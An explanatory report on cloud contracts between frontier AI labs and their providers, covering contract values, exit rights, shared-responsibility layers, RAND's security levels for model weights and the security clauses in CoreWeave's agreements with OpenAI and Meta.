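# Cloud contracts between frontier AI labs and their providers: what they settle about the security of model weights

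## What does a lab hand over when it rents its data centers?

Frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable AI models, do most of their computing on machines rented from providers, the companies that supply and run the computers. The contracts last up to ten years and can be worth more than a hundred billion dollars. Some providers are hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and, by most counts, Oracle. Others are neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nscale that mainly rent out AI chips.

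Most exclusive deals between labs and cloud providers have ended, including the best known, Microsoft's with OpenAI, which ended in stages up to April 2026. Labs are now tied to providers by minimum spending commitments, reserved capacity or building leases. In each case, the two sides also divide control over the place where the lab's models are kept. They settle who has the keys to the building, who opens a machine when it fails and who administers the software beneath the lab's own.

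### Model weights and the chips they need

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Running the model afterwards (inference, or serving) uses them to calculate an answer from a user's input, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

RAND (2024), a report on weight theft by the American research organization of that name, explains why stealing a model's weights is so advantageous. To reproduce a model from scratch, a competitor needs computing power, training data and the engineers' accumulated improvements to the method. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word), and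 a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The lab's usage limits and monitoring do not apply to the stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Few labs do all of this in their own buildings because it takes so much computing. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one AI chip working for a year. If the true figure were 5,000, a lab that wanted to finish in three months would need 20,000 chips, wired together closely enough to work on one calculation. Serving a model also takes many chips, because the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes and a single chip holds a few hundred gigabytes at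 most, so each running copy occupies a group of chips. A lab with millions of users runs many copies at once, and the weights must be present everywhere it runs them.

Few young companies can pay for this out of income. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and ended the year with $54.6 billion in hosting and computing commitments that it could not cancel (Business Standard, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026). By early 2026 its long-term commitments had passed $417 billion and covered 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity. A large nuclear reactor delivers about one gigawatt. The hyperscalers already have land, grid connections, staff and credit. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, sell its models to their cloud customers and compete with it through their own models.

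### Six layers, four arrangements

An AI data center is a stack of layers. The bottom layer is the land, grid connection and cooling. The next is the building, with its doors, cameras, visitor rules and guards. The building holds the chips, servers, storage and cables, which technicians come in to repair. Host software starts each physical machine and divides it among customers through virtualization. The customer's own systems run on top of that, meaning its guest operating systems, training code, access rules and encryption keys. The model is the top layer.

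The order matters because whoever controls one layer can usually control the layers above it. An administrator of the host software can normally read the memory of any system running on it, and a technician with physical access can attach a device that the software above may never detect. Encryption protects weights in storage and on their way between sites, but a chip ordinarily calculates with unencrypted numbers. Confidential computing is meant to stop the machine's operator from reading data during processing, using hardware that keeps the data encrypted or isolated. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that it was the strategic next step for protecting weights, though RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

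Who controls each layer depends on the arrangement:

| Layer | Ordinary cloud | Dedicated cluster run by the provider | Leased building, lab's own machines | Building the lab owns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site and power | Provider | Provider | Landlord | Lab, with a power utility |
| Building and guards | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Landlord, or lab if the lease allows | Lab |
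| Hardware and repair | Provider | Provider | Lab | Lab |
| Host software | Provider | Provider | Lab | Lab |
| Customer's systems | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Model | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |

AWS and CoreWeave publish how they divide responsibilities with their customers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Shared Responsibility Model Explained*, an organization that owns its building is traditionally responsible for its entire environment, including the building's physical security. Leases vary more. The table shows the usual starting point, but a particular lease may assign the guards or the repair work to the other party.

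A dedicated cluster is a set of machines that the provider reserves for one customer. The lab no longer shares servers with strangers, which prevents attacks from other customers on the same machine, but the division of control is the same as in the ordinary cloud. The provider's employees still guard the doors, replace the parts and administer the host software. Control shifts to the lab only when it brings in its own machines, and even a lab that owns the building depends on a chip maker, a utility and probably some contractors.

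### Shared responsibility

The cloud industry calls the division of security work between provider and customer shared responsibility. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS secures the host operating system, the virtualization layer and everything beneath them, including the facilities. It calls this security "of" the cloud, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud.

How security responsibilities are divided between provider and customer depends on the service. A customer that rents virtual machines from AWS manages the guest operating system, its updates and its firewall. If the same customer uses AWS's S3 storage service, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer manages only its data, the encryption options and the access permissions. So a lab that stores a copy of its weights in S3 gives up one more layer than it does on the machines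 that run the model. CoreWeave's *What is a Shared Responsibility Model?* describes much the same split, with CoreWeave responsible for the physical, network, compute and platform layers and the client responsible for the data, access, application and customer layers.

AWS says a customer "fully inherits" its physical and environmental controls. The lab gets whatever protection AWS has chosen for the building, and checks it by reading AWS's control and compliance documents. According to the security company CrowdStrike, neither the customer nor the provider has authority over how the other protects its assets, and a customer cannot dictate how or when its provider does monitoring and testing. CrowdStrike says the customer can expect regular audit reports and a service agreement that outlines the provider's steps.

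Under the standard model, the provider therefore makes many of the decisions that affect the risk of theft. It decides whom to hire for the data hall and how thoroughly to vet them, when to patch the host software, what to do with a failed drive that once held weights, and how closely to watch its own administrators. A lab can ask about all of these decisions and bargain over some of them.

CoreWeave houses some of its infrastructure with colocation companies, which rent out space and power in their buildings. A lab whose hardware is in one of these buildings also relies on the landlord, with which it may have no contract. CoreWeave requires colocation companies to follow SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two general frameworks for managing and auditing information security, for the length of their contracts with it. It also limits access to its infrastructure to its own authorized personnel.

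Renting data centers is often a good trade for a small company. RAND notes that organizations gain various protections by using modern platforms and cloud providers. It advises those at the bottom of its security scale to rely on existing security products, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce vulnerabilities than to fix them. The trade becomes a problem when attackers are more capable.

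### Three kinds of contract

A spending commitment is a promise to buy a minimum amount of a provider's services over a term, whether or not the lab uses them. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports this figure from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Such a commitment need not name a building, and by itself it gives the lab no say over one.

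A capacity agreement is a contract for a stated quantity of chips or power, often delivered in stages at named sites. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029. Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, and different rates until then. When both sides know in advance which machines and site the contract covers, a lab with enough bargaining power can attach security conditions to them.

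A data-center lease is a contract for all or part of a building, where the tenant may install and run its own machines. Of the three kinds of contract, only this one by its nature lets the lab take over the hardware and the host software. The lab must then buy and maintain both and provide the staff to run them.

All three can bind a lab for years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes a mismatch for investors, since Anthropic owes the money while its customers can leave at any time. The commitment also affects security, because a lab that comes to dislike its provider's guards or hiring cannot stop paying unless it negotiated that right when it signed.

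### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much the lost layers matter depends on the attacker, and RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* provides the usual terms for describing attackers. The research team interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff from frontier AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, which it calls attack vectors. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-in. The team sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by their people, time, money and existing access. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which category of attacker a system at each level should be able to stop.

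| Level | Should stop | Rough size of such an operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access |
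| SL4 | Standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL3 system also has everything that RAND lists for SL1 and SL2. RAND's claims get more cautious at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that somebody "could plausibly" claim thwarts most of them, and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. RAND also says that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so labs have considerable room for judgment in describing their own level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore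 and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on the theft of research ideas, reprints both sets of definitions and builds on them.

The experts also estimated how likely each category of attacker is to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with SL1 protection. Success means a useful step toward the weights, not necessarily stealing them. By a count of the ratings, nine of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but open to OC4 or OC5, though RAND reports eight. Four of the nine attack the lower layers directly: slipping past a building's access controls, defeating a machine's physical protection, armed break-in and military takeover. A crime syndicate has at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding by slipping past access controls, compared with 40 to 60 percent for a standard state operation and more than 80 percent for a top-priority one.

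Criminals can exploit the lower layers too. RAND estimates that a criminal syndicate has a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with bribery, and in a rented data center its targets include the provider's staff. Still, the attacks that require a state's resources are concentrated on the layers a lab hands over when it rents. The experts disagreed more about physical, supply-chain and human attacks than about ordinary hacking, so the estimates most relevant to a rented data center are also among the least certain.

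RAND wrote its security measures for AI organizations to carry out themselves. For physical security, a cloud provider's data center is enough at SL1. SL2 adds guards, entry for authorized people only, and a visitor log. SL3 adds frequent sweeps for intruders and routine sweeps for unauthorized devices, and RAND warns that operators may have to set up data centers differently at SL4. A lab can order these measures in its own building, but if it rents, it has to find a provider that already takes them or persuade one to start, and then rely on the word of the provider or its auditor. Which security level can a lab reach if it does not control the lower layers?

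## What have the labs signed, and how binding is it?

A lab can press its provider for better security if it can credibly threaten to leave. For years OpenAI could not make that threat, because Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. Now both OpenAI and Anthropic rent from many companies, and some of their commitments run into the 2040s.

### How Microsoft's exclusive role ended

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI's announcement already described Microsoft's cloud role as exclusive, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates the exclusivity to 2023. Under that arrangement, OpenAI could rent computing capacity only from Microsoft, so it trained and served its models on Azure.

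The companies loosened this in January 2025, when Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity but kept a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new piece of business first, and could go to a competitor only if Microsoft did not want it or lacked the machines for it.

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it and Microsoft rewrote their terms again. OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft dropped its right of first refusal, which had given it a say over where OpenAI ran its computing.

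Until April 27, 2026, Microsoft was the only cloud provider that could sell access to OpenAI's API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. An amendment to the companies' contract that day, at least the third revision since the start of 2025 by SiliconANGLE's count, allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud. Amazon's chief executive said the same day that his company would offer the models within weeks. The amendment also made Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models, which runs through 2032, nonexclusive.

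Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and OpenAI's products still ship there first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, that exception requires Microsoft to be both unable and unwilling. OpenAI will also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, now up to a cap.

### OpenAI's other providers

OpenAI began signing with other companies soon after January 2025. It signed three contracts with CoreWeave between March and September 2025, worth up to $22.4 billion in total. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion deal with OpenAI a few days after Microsoft dropped its right of first refusal, and in February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon enlarged the deal by $100 billion over eight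 years.

Those contracts total about $460 billion, compared with $250 billion for Azure. The comparison is rough because some of the figures are ceilings and the Oracle figure comes from a press report, but it suggests that Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's largest supplier by contract value.

Less is public about OpenAI's right to leave any of these contracts. OpenAI would have to describe its important contracts to investors if it sold shares to the public. It has filed confidentially for a listing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the listing will not happen in 2026.

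### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's contracts are easier to examine because it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It published its S-1 on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. The figures changed between versions, so press reports from different weeks disagree. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a draft that reached the press in October had minimums of $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives $114.5 billion and $44.9 billion, taken from the S-1 itself. By the November 2 amendment, the Google minimum was $121.3 billion, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic signed the Google deal in March and kept amending it through October. The Amazon minimum stayed at $110.0 billion throughout.

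The table gives the latest figures as of late November 2026. Figures marked "at least" are minimums, and those marked "up to" are maximums that the lab may never reach.

| Parties | Date | Type | Value | Term | Exclusivity | Right to cancel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 2019; $250 billion added October 2025; last amended April 2026 | Spending commitment | $250 billion | Not announced | Ended in stages; products still ship first on Azure, with an exception | Not announced |
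| OpenAI and CoreWeave | March to September 2025 | Capacity agreement | Up to $22.4 billion | Several years | None announced | Not announced |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Reported September 2025 | Capacity agreement | About $300 billion | About five years | None announced | Not announced |
| OpenAI and Amazon | November 2025; enlarged February 2026 | Capacity agreement | $38 billion, then $100 billion more | Seven years; eight for the addition | None announced | Not announced |
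| Anthropic and Microsoft | November 2025 | Spending commitment | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | None reported | Only for Microsoft's uncured material breach, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| Anthropic and Google | March 2026; amended through October | Spending commitment | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | None reported | Only for Google's uncured material breach |
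| Anthropic and Amazon | April 2026 | Spending commitment | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | None reported | Only for Amazon's uncured material breach |
| Anthropic and SpaceXAI | May 2026; amended through October | Capacity agreement | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | None reported; Anthropic took all of one site | Either side, on 90 days' notice, after January and March 2027 |
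| Anthropic and Nscale | August 2026 | Capacity agreement | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | None reported | Missed delivery or availability targets, or uncured material breach |
| Anthropic and Lambda | In the S-1, October 2026 | Capacity agreement | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | None reported | Either side can end $34.9 billion if Lambda lacks its building lease in time; otherwise breach or missed milestones |
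| Anthropic and Broadcom | In the S-1, October 2026 | Equipment leases (Google's TPU chips) | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five years each | None reported | Only on default |
| Anthropic and AMD | In the S-1, October 2026 | Hardware supply | Expected to pass $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | None reported | Only for AMD's uncured material breach |
| Anthropic and CoreWeave | 2026 | Capacity agreement | Reported at $6.8 billion | Several years | None announced | Not announced |
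| Anthropic and TeraWulf | July 2026 | Data-center lease, about 401 megawatts | Not in the S-1 list | 20 years | None reported | Not announced |

The CoreWeave and TeraWulf rows come from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors. CoreWeave announced its Anthropic contract in a press release but not in any of its securities filings. Anthropic also has a deal with Akamai, a cloud and content-delivery company, which is not among the contracts Tom's Hardware lists from the S-1. Tom's Hardware gives the Microsoft end date as May 2033, while Sean gives it as June 2033.

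Several rows describe deals that are not ordinary cloud contracts. Anthropic rents TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, through Broadcom as equipment, and it has started leasing buildings to put chips in. It calls this approach Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes the idea as committing to the building early and choosing the chips later. The first such facility opened in 2026, and Fluidstack is one of the companies that develop and operate these sites for Anthropic. Because Anthropic leases the chips but another company still runs the building, these sites do not fit neatly into the four arrangements described earlier.

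Some of the power and data-center arrangements have initial terms of 20 years and include take-or-pay clauses, under which Anthropic pays whether or not it takes delivery. The chip leases run five years. A lab with a 20-year data-center contract will therefore replace the machines inside the building several times before it can leave.

### Does SpaceX's 90-day exit survive?

SpaceXAI's contract with Anthropic is unusual because either side can leave it without giving a reason, though not until 2027. The companies have changed the contract several times since they announced it, but this right remains.

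Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026 that it would take all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms each company later filed. In its June prospectus, SpaceX gave a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips across two sites. After the first three months, either party could give 90 days' notice to end the deal, which would have let it leave by early November 2026.

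In its October S-1 Anthropic described several agreements, with a full monthly rate about two and a half times the June price. They still contain the 90-day clause, but neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which now end in January and March 2027. Anthropic kept these terms in its November 10 amendment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). The filing gives only the months, so estimates of the earliest exit vary. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the two agreements could end in early April and at the end of May, while Infobae estimates late April and late June.

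The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum. If either party gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would pay only for the months up to the spring or early summer of 2027. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, the six months from December 2026 through May 2027 would cost less than $19 billion, even if both agreements ran throughout.

It is uncertain whether anyone will use the exit. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) assumes that Anthropic would drop the SpaceX capacity first. Anthropic told investors that it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, at a much higher price than under its long-term contracts, and that it means to replace such capacity as its own sites open. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said on November 18 that Anthropic had told him it was extremely likely to keep renting and would probably want another 10 gigawatts. *SpaceX in Mad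 Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (IBTimes UK, 2026) points out that no contract backs this prospective demand, and Musk has a commercial reason to overstate it. According to an unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts, which circulated online in November, the contract would end by mid-2027.

The exit clause has also helped keep the contract text out of public view. In May, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered publishing its Anthropic agreements. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on them, partly because either party could leave on 90 days' notice. Companies do not have to publish contracts they do not depend on, so any terms in these agreements about guards or access to machines can stay private.

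### What "non-cancelable" means

In the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts, "non-cancelable" means that Anthropic cannot terminate for convenience, such as when it has changed its mind or found a better price. Anthropic keeps a narrower right to terminate for cause if the provider commits a material breach and does not fix, or "cure", it within a set time after Anthropic gives notice. A material breach is a failure serious enough to deprive the other party of what it signed up for.

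If a provider's data center failed for a week, Anthropic could complain, but the contract and its minimum payment would continue if the provider restored service within the cure period. Anthropic could leave only if the failure was serious enough and the provider didn't fix it. The contract's exact wording determines what counts as serious and what counts as fixed. A provider can usually keep the contract by correcting the problem, so the clause is more useful for getting problems fixed than for leaving.

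The minimums add a second restraint. According to Sean, if Anthropic spends less than it promised with Google or Amazon, it must pay that provider the difference, called a true-up. If Anthropic had spent only $70 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and the contract measures the shortfall over the whole term, it would owe the remaining $40 billion. Anthropic could move its models off Amazon's machines before then without canceling anything, but it would pay for both the capacity it left and the capacity that replaced it.

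Providers may deliver capacity late or not at all. Anthropic can drop any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, and it pays Nscale only as Nscale delivers capacity and Anthropic accepts it. Microsoft told investors in late October that some chips it rents from other companies would arrive later than planned. Because hyperscalers can rent chips this way, a lab that signs with one may have its work run on another company's machines.

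The neocloud contracts have further conditions and may fail before any machines arrive. In August, Nscale announced a six-year, $45 billion deal at a campus in West Virginia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*), but it is only obliged to make best efforts to finance the project. On the day Anthropic listed, the technology analyst Nick Patience wrote that Nscale had yet to find the money. He also wrote that Lambda had missed its lease deadline, so Anthropic may now end $34.9 billion of that contract. Nvidia has said that it will support neoclouds selectively, and only once they have their own financing and working capacity.

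A promise to pay also depends on the company's ability to keep it. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and owed $69.8 billion over the following twelve months, by Sean's account, so it can meet the near-term payments. Most of the money falls due later, and Anthropic told investors that its ability to pay depends on growth in customers and revenue. If that growth stopped, its providers would have to choose between enforcing the contracts and renegotiating them, and a renegotiation could reopen other terms.

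The cause that matters for security is a breach of a security duty. A provider that vets its technicians badly or patches its host software slowly breaches the contract only if the contract sets a standard for vetting or patching.

### Why the published totals differ

Reports in 2026 put Anthropic's computing commitments at between $417 billion and $900.9 billion. The figures differ partly because the company signed new contracts throughout the year and partly because they count different things.

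The $417 billion figure comes from the confidential draft of the prospectus. Business Standard dates it to early 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), relaying Fortune, dates it to December 31, 2025. The December date is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's accounts. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had $54.6 billion in purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion in leases that had not yet started, together only a quarter of $417 billion. The figure probably includes contracts that Anthropic signed in the first months of 2026. Fortune also gave a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, which adds $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031.

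Reuters reported on September 29 that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. Reuters said that about 80 percent of this was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The $518 billion is a forecast, so it can include money that no contract yet requires.

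The figure of about $750 billion comes from reports on the October draft. Parekh's breakdown consists of the three hyperscalers, up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, more than $160 billion for Broadcom, some other clouds, and up to $150 billion that Anthropic was still negotiating. Up to a fifth of the total was therefore not under contract. After the S-1 came out, the financial news site MarketWatch got as much as $807 billion, and Tom's Hardware between $782 billion and $807 billion, by adding up every deal Anthropic had named. Those sums mix minimums, maximums and estimates. For example, they count the full $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, though either side can end that contract in 2027.

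Anthropic left its total blank in the October filing, put it at $895.4 billion on November 2, and raised it to $900.9 billion on November 10. The total covers purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of it before the end of 2030 and substantially all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The long horizon makes a direct comparison with the $518 billion imprecise, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The total also includes contracts outside the published lists. The deals Anthropic named add up to over $80 billion less than the total, even with the latest Google minimum and the highest TPU estimate. Long power and building contracts probably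 account for much of the difference.

The $900.9 billion figure is the best single measure of what Anthropic has signed, because the company calculated it and is legally responsible for the filing it comes from. But it overstates what binds Anthropic today. On November 2 the company disclosed that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depended on conditions not yet met, such as a provider finding financing, or came from contracts that could be terminated. The remaining $680 billion or so, roughly three-quarters of the total, was neither conditional nor terminable.

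The SpaceXAI contracts make that division somewhat uncertain. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027, which is less than two months of payments at the full SpaceXAI rate, so Anthropic probably counted those contracts elsewhere.

### How much exclusivity remains

The labs have made almost no commitment to use a single provider for computing. OpenAI can train and serve its models anywhere, and Microsoft's remaining privileges concern the order in which products launch. None of the published accounts of Anthropic's S-1 describes a promise to use one provider. Anthropic spreads its work across AWS's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips, and uses its own software to divide the load.

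Anthropic still cannot move all its work freely. Trainium capacity comes through Amazon, so work that Anthropic has tuned for those chips has no other obvious place to run. Demand for computing has also exceeded supply for as long as Anthropic has been reporting, and a lab that cannot find spare capacity elsewhere has to stay with its provider even if its contract allows it to leave.

Some newer contracts are exclusive in a different way, because the provider reserves a whole site for one lab. Anthropic took all of the more than 220,000 chips at Colossus 1, and TeraWulf is building it a campus in Kentucky. A lab that is the only customer at a site can ask for changes without affecting other customers, which is hard in a building it shares with thousands of other companies.

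## What do the contracts say about security?

CoreWeave has filed several of its customer contracts, partly redacted, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They show in unusual detail what a provider promises a lab. The most relevant is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025. A master services agreement sets the general terms between two companies, and order forms set the quantities and prices. This one covers a bare-metal service, in which the customer rents whole physical servers, usually without the provider's virtualization layer.

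The published text doesn't mention model weights by name, but they fall under "Processed Customer Data", which covers any file that OpenAI uploads, creates or stores in its part of the system. CoreWeave may not access or disclose these files unless the law requires it, and then it must tell OpenAI first. It also may not reverse-engineer them or give copies to anyone else.

Meta, which develops its own AI models, also rents from CoreWeave. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta addresses mostly the same subjects but gives the customer weaker rights in several places. The table compares the main text of the two contracts, without their attachments.

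| Point | OpenAI's contract | Meta's contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security standard | Minimums in an attachment, plus recognized industry standards (SOC 2 and ISO are examples) | Industry practice, plus an attachment |
| Audit | OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems and ask about its standards | Meta may ask about CoreWeave's practices |
| Staff screening | No requirement for CoreWeave | People with access to Meta's data owe confidentiality |
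| Named sites | None | None in the clauses on services and security |
| Notice of a breach | "Without undue delay"; exact period redacted | Immediately, within a redacted limit |
| Security upgrades | CoreWeave must provide them unless impracticable; OpenAI pays cost plus a margin | CoreWeave may choose to provide them; Meta pays a fee |
| Termination for a security failure | Only as an uncured material breach; one passage redacted | Only as an uncured material breach |
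| Liability for a security failure | Separate cap, amount redacted | Separate cap, amount redacted |

### The standard CoreWeave has to meet

CoreWeave must protect OpenAI's data at least as rigorously as its own, meet the minimums in an attachment called Exhibit E, and keep up with recognized standards for similar cloud services in the same countries. The parties call these requirements the Security Standards. If cloud companies generally adopted a tougher published standard, CoreWeave would have to follow it, but a single lab's need for unusual protection would not make the requirements stricter.

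OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave makes OpenAI responsible for securing its own environment and data, except where CoreWeave causes an incident by breaching the Security Standards. If hackers from a foreign intelligence agency copied OpenAI's weights through a previously unknown flaw in CoreWeave's network equipment, CoreWeave would probably not have breached the contract, provided it had met those standards. OpenAI would then bear the loss and have no obvious ground for ending the contract.

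OpenAI would have a stronger case if a CoreWeave technician took the weights. CoreWeave promised not to access the data or let its staff or subcontractors copy it for others. It is also responsible for its subcontractors' actions as if they were its own. CoreWeave could reply that it hadn't permitted the copying because the technician acted against its orders. The outcome might then depend on how well it had supervised the technician.

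An older contract, which CoreWeave filed in March 2025 with the registration statement for its stock-market listing, gave the customer more protection against outsiders' claims. CoreWeave agreed to cover such claims over any security incident, except to the extent that the customer had caused it, so it would have to pay even if nobody could establish how the attackers got in. Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave covers these claims only if they arise from its own failure, such as negligence or a breach of the Security Standards. The change matters most for the most capable attackers, who are the most likely to succeed against a provider that did nothing wrong.

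### What SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP test

The published standard depends heavily on industry norms such as SOC 2, a report by an independent accounting firm on a provider's security controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria, and the provider designs its own controls to meet them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also sample records from a period, usually several months, to check whether staff followed the controls.

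ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To earn a certificate, a company has to assess its risks, choose controls to address them, and review the results regularly. The company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a customer has to check that the data hall holding its machines is among them.

FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services for federal agencies, is more prescriptive. Its requirements come from a government catalog of controls, including staff screening and physical access, and get stricter as the possible harm from a breach rises. Assessors also try to break into the service. Even the strictest tier is for unclassified data. The main text of OpenAI's contract does not mention FedRAMP.

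Auditors under these schemes can tell a lab whether guards signed visitors in, whether administrators lost their access when they left the company, and whether engineers installed patches on time. But an auditor who samples visitor logs will not learn that a technician with a valid badge took a bribe, and a two-week penetration test is far less demanding than a top-priority state operation. A provider can also hold a clean SOC 2 report without doing the device sweeps that RAND lists for SL3, if it leaves them out of its own list of controls.

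A security certificate shows that a provider is well run by commercial standards. It is weak evidence about whether the provider could stop a state from stealing model weights, and a lab that relies on the certificate alone has no contractual promise of that protection.

### Inspection, staff and sites

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave refers to OpenAI's "right to conduct" security testing, which includes scanning CoreWeave's systems and trying to penetrate them. This goes well beyond reading audit reports. CrowdStrike's general account of cloud security, in which customers cannot dictate how providers test, does not describe this relationship well.

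When OpenAI tests the system, it must take reasonable care not to cause an incident, and any interruption the test causes does not count against CoreWeave's availability targets. OpenAI must promptly give CoreWeave the results, which become CoreWeave's confidential information, except that results about parts of the system built to OpenAI's specifications are confidential to both companies. If OpenAI found a serious weakness, it could press CoreWeave to fix it but could not freely tell the public.

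Software testing also reveals little about guards, locks and technicians. The main text gives OpenAI no right to visit a data center or examine staff records. CoreWeave must provide information about its security standards on reasonable request, and its staff must have "sufficient experience, skills, and expertise", which is a test of competence. The only mention of screening is in OpenAI's duty to protect its own account credentials. Meta likewise must check the trustworthiness of the people it gives account access. CoreWeave promises Meta that people who may access Meta's data have a duty of confidentiality, but that duty would not reveal that one of them was working for a foreign government.

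OpenAI has more say over subcontractors. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written approval before giving an outside company any work that materially affects the service, but it doesn't need approval to use its own affiliates. This could let OpenAI reject a landlord or a maintenance company it distrusted. CoreWeave redacted the names of the subcontractors that OpenAI had already approved. CoreWeave would also have to report a break-in at a subcontractor's facility associated with OpenAI's confidential information, even if the intruder took nothing, because unauthorized entry there counts as a security incident.

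### Who pays for stronger security

OpenAI can request more security than the Security Standards require, and the contract treats the request as an order for a new feature. CoreWeave must provide the feature unless doing so is technologically or commercially impracticable. The two companies then agree on an order form with a higher fee, based on CoreWeave's cost plus a margin similar to the one on its other services. For example, if extra guards and vetting cost CoreWeave $20 million a year and the margin were 25% of that cost, OpenAI would pay $25 million a year for them.

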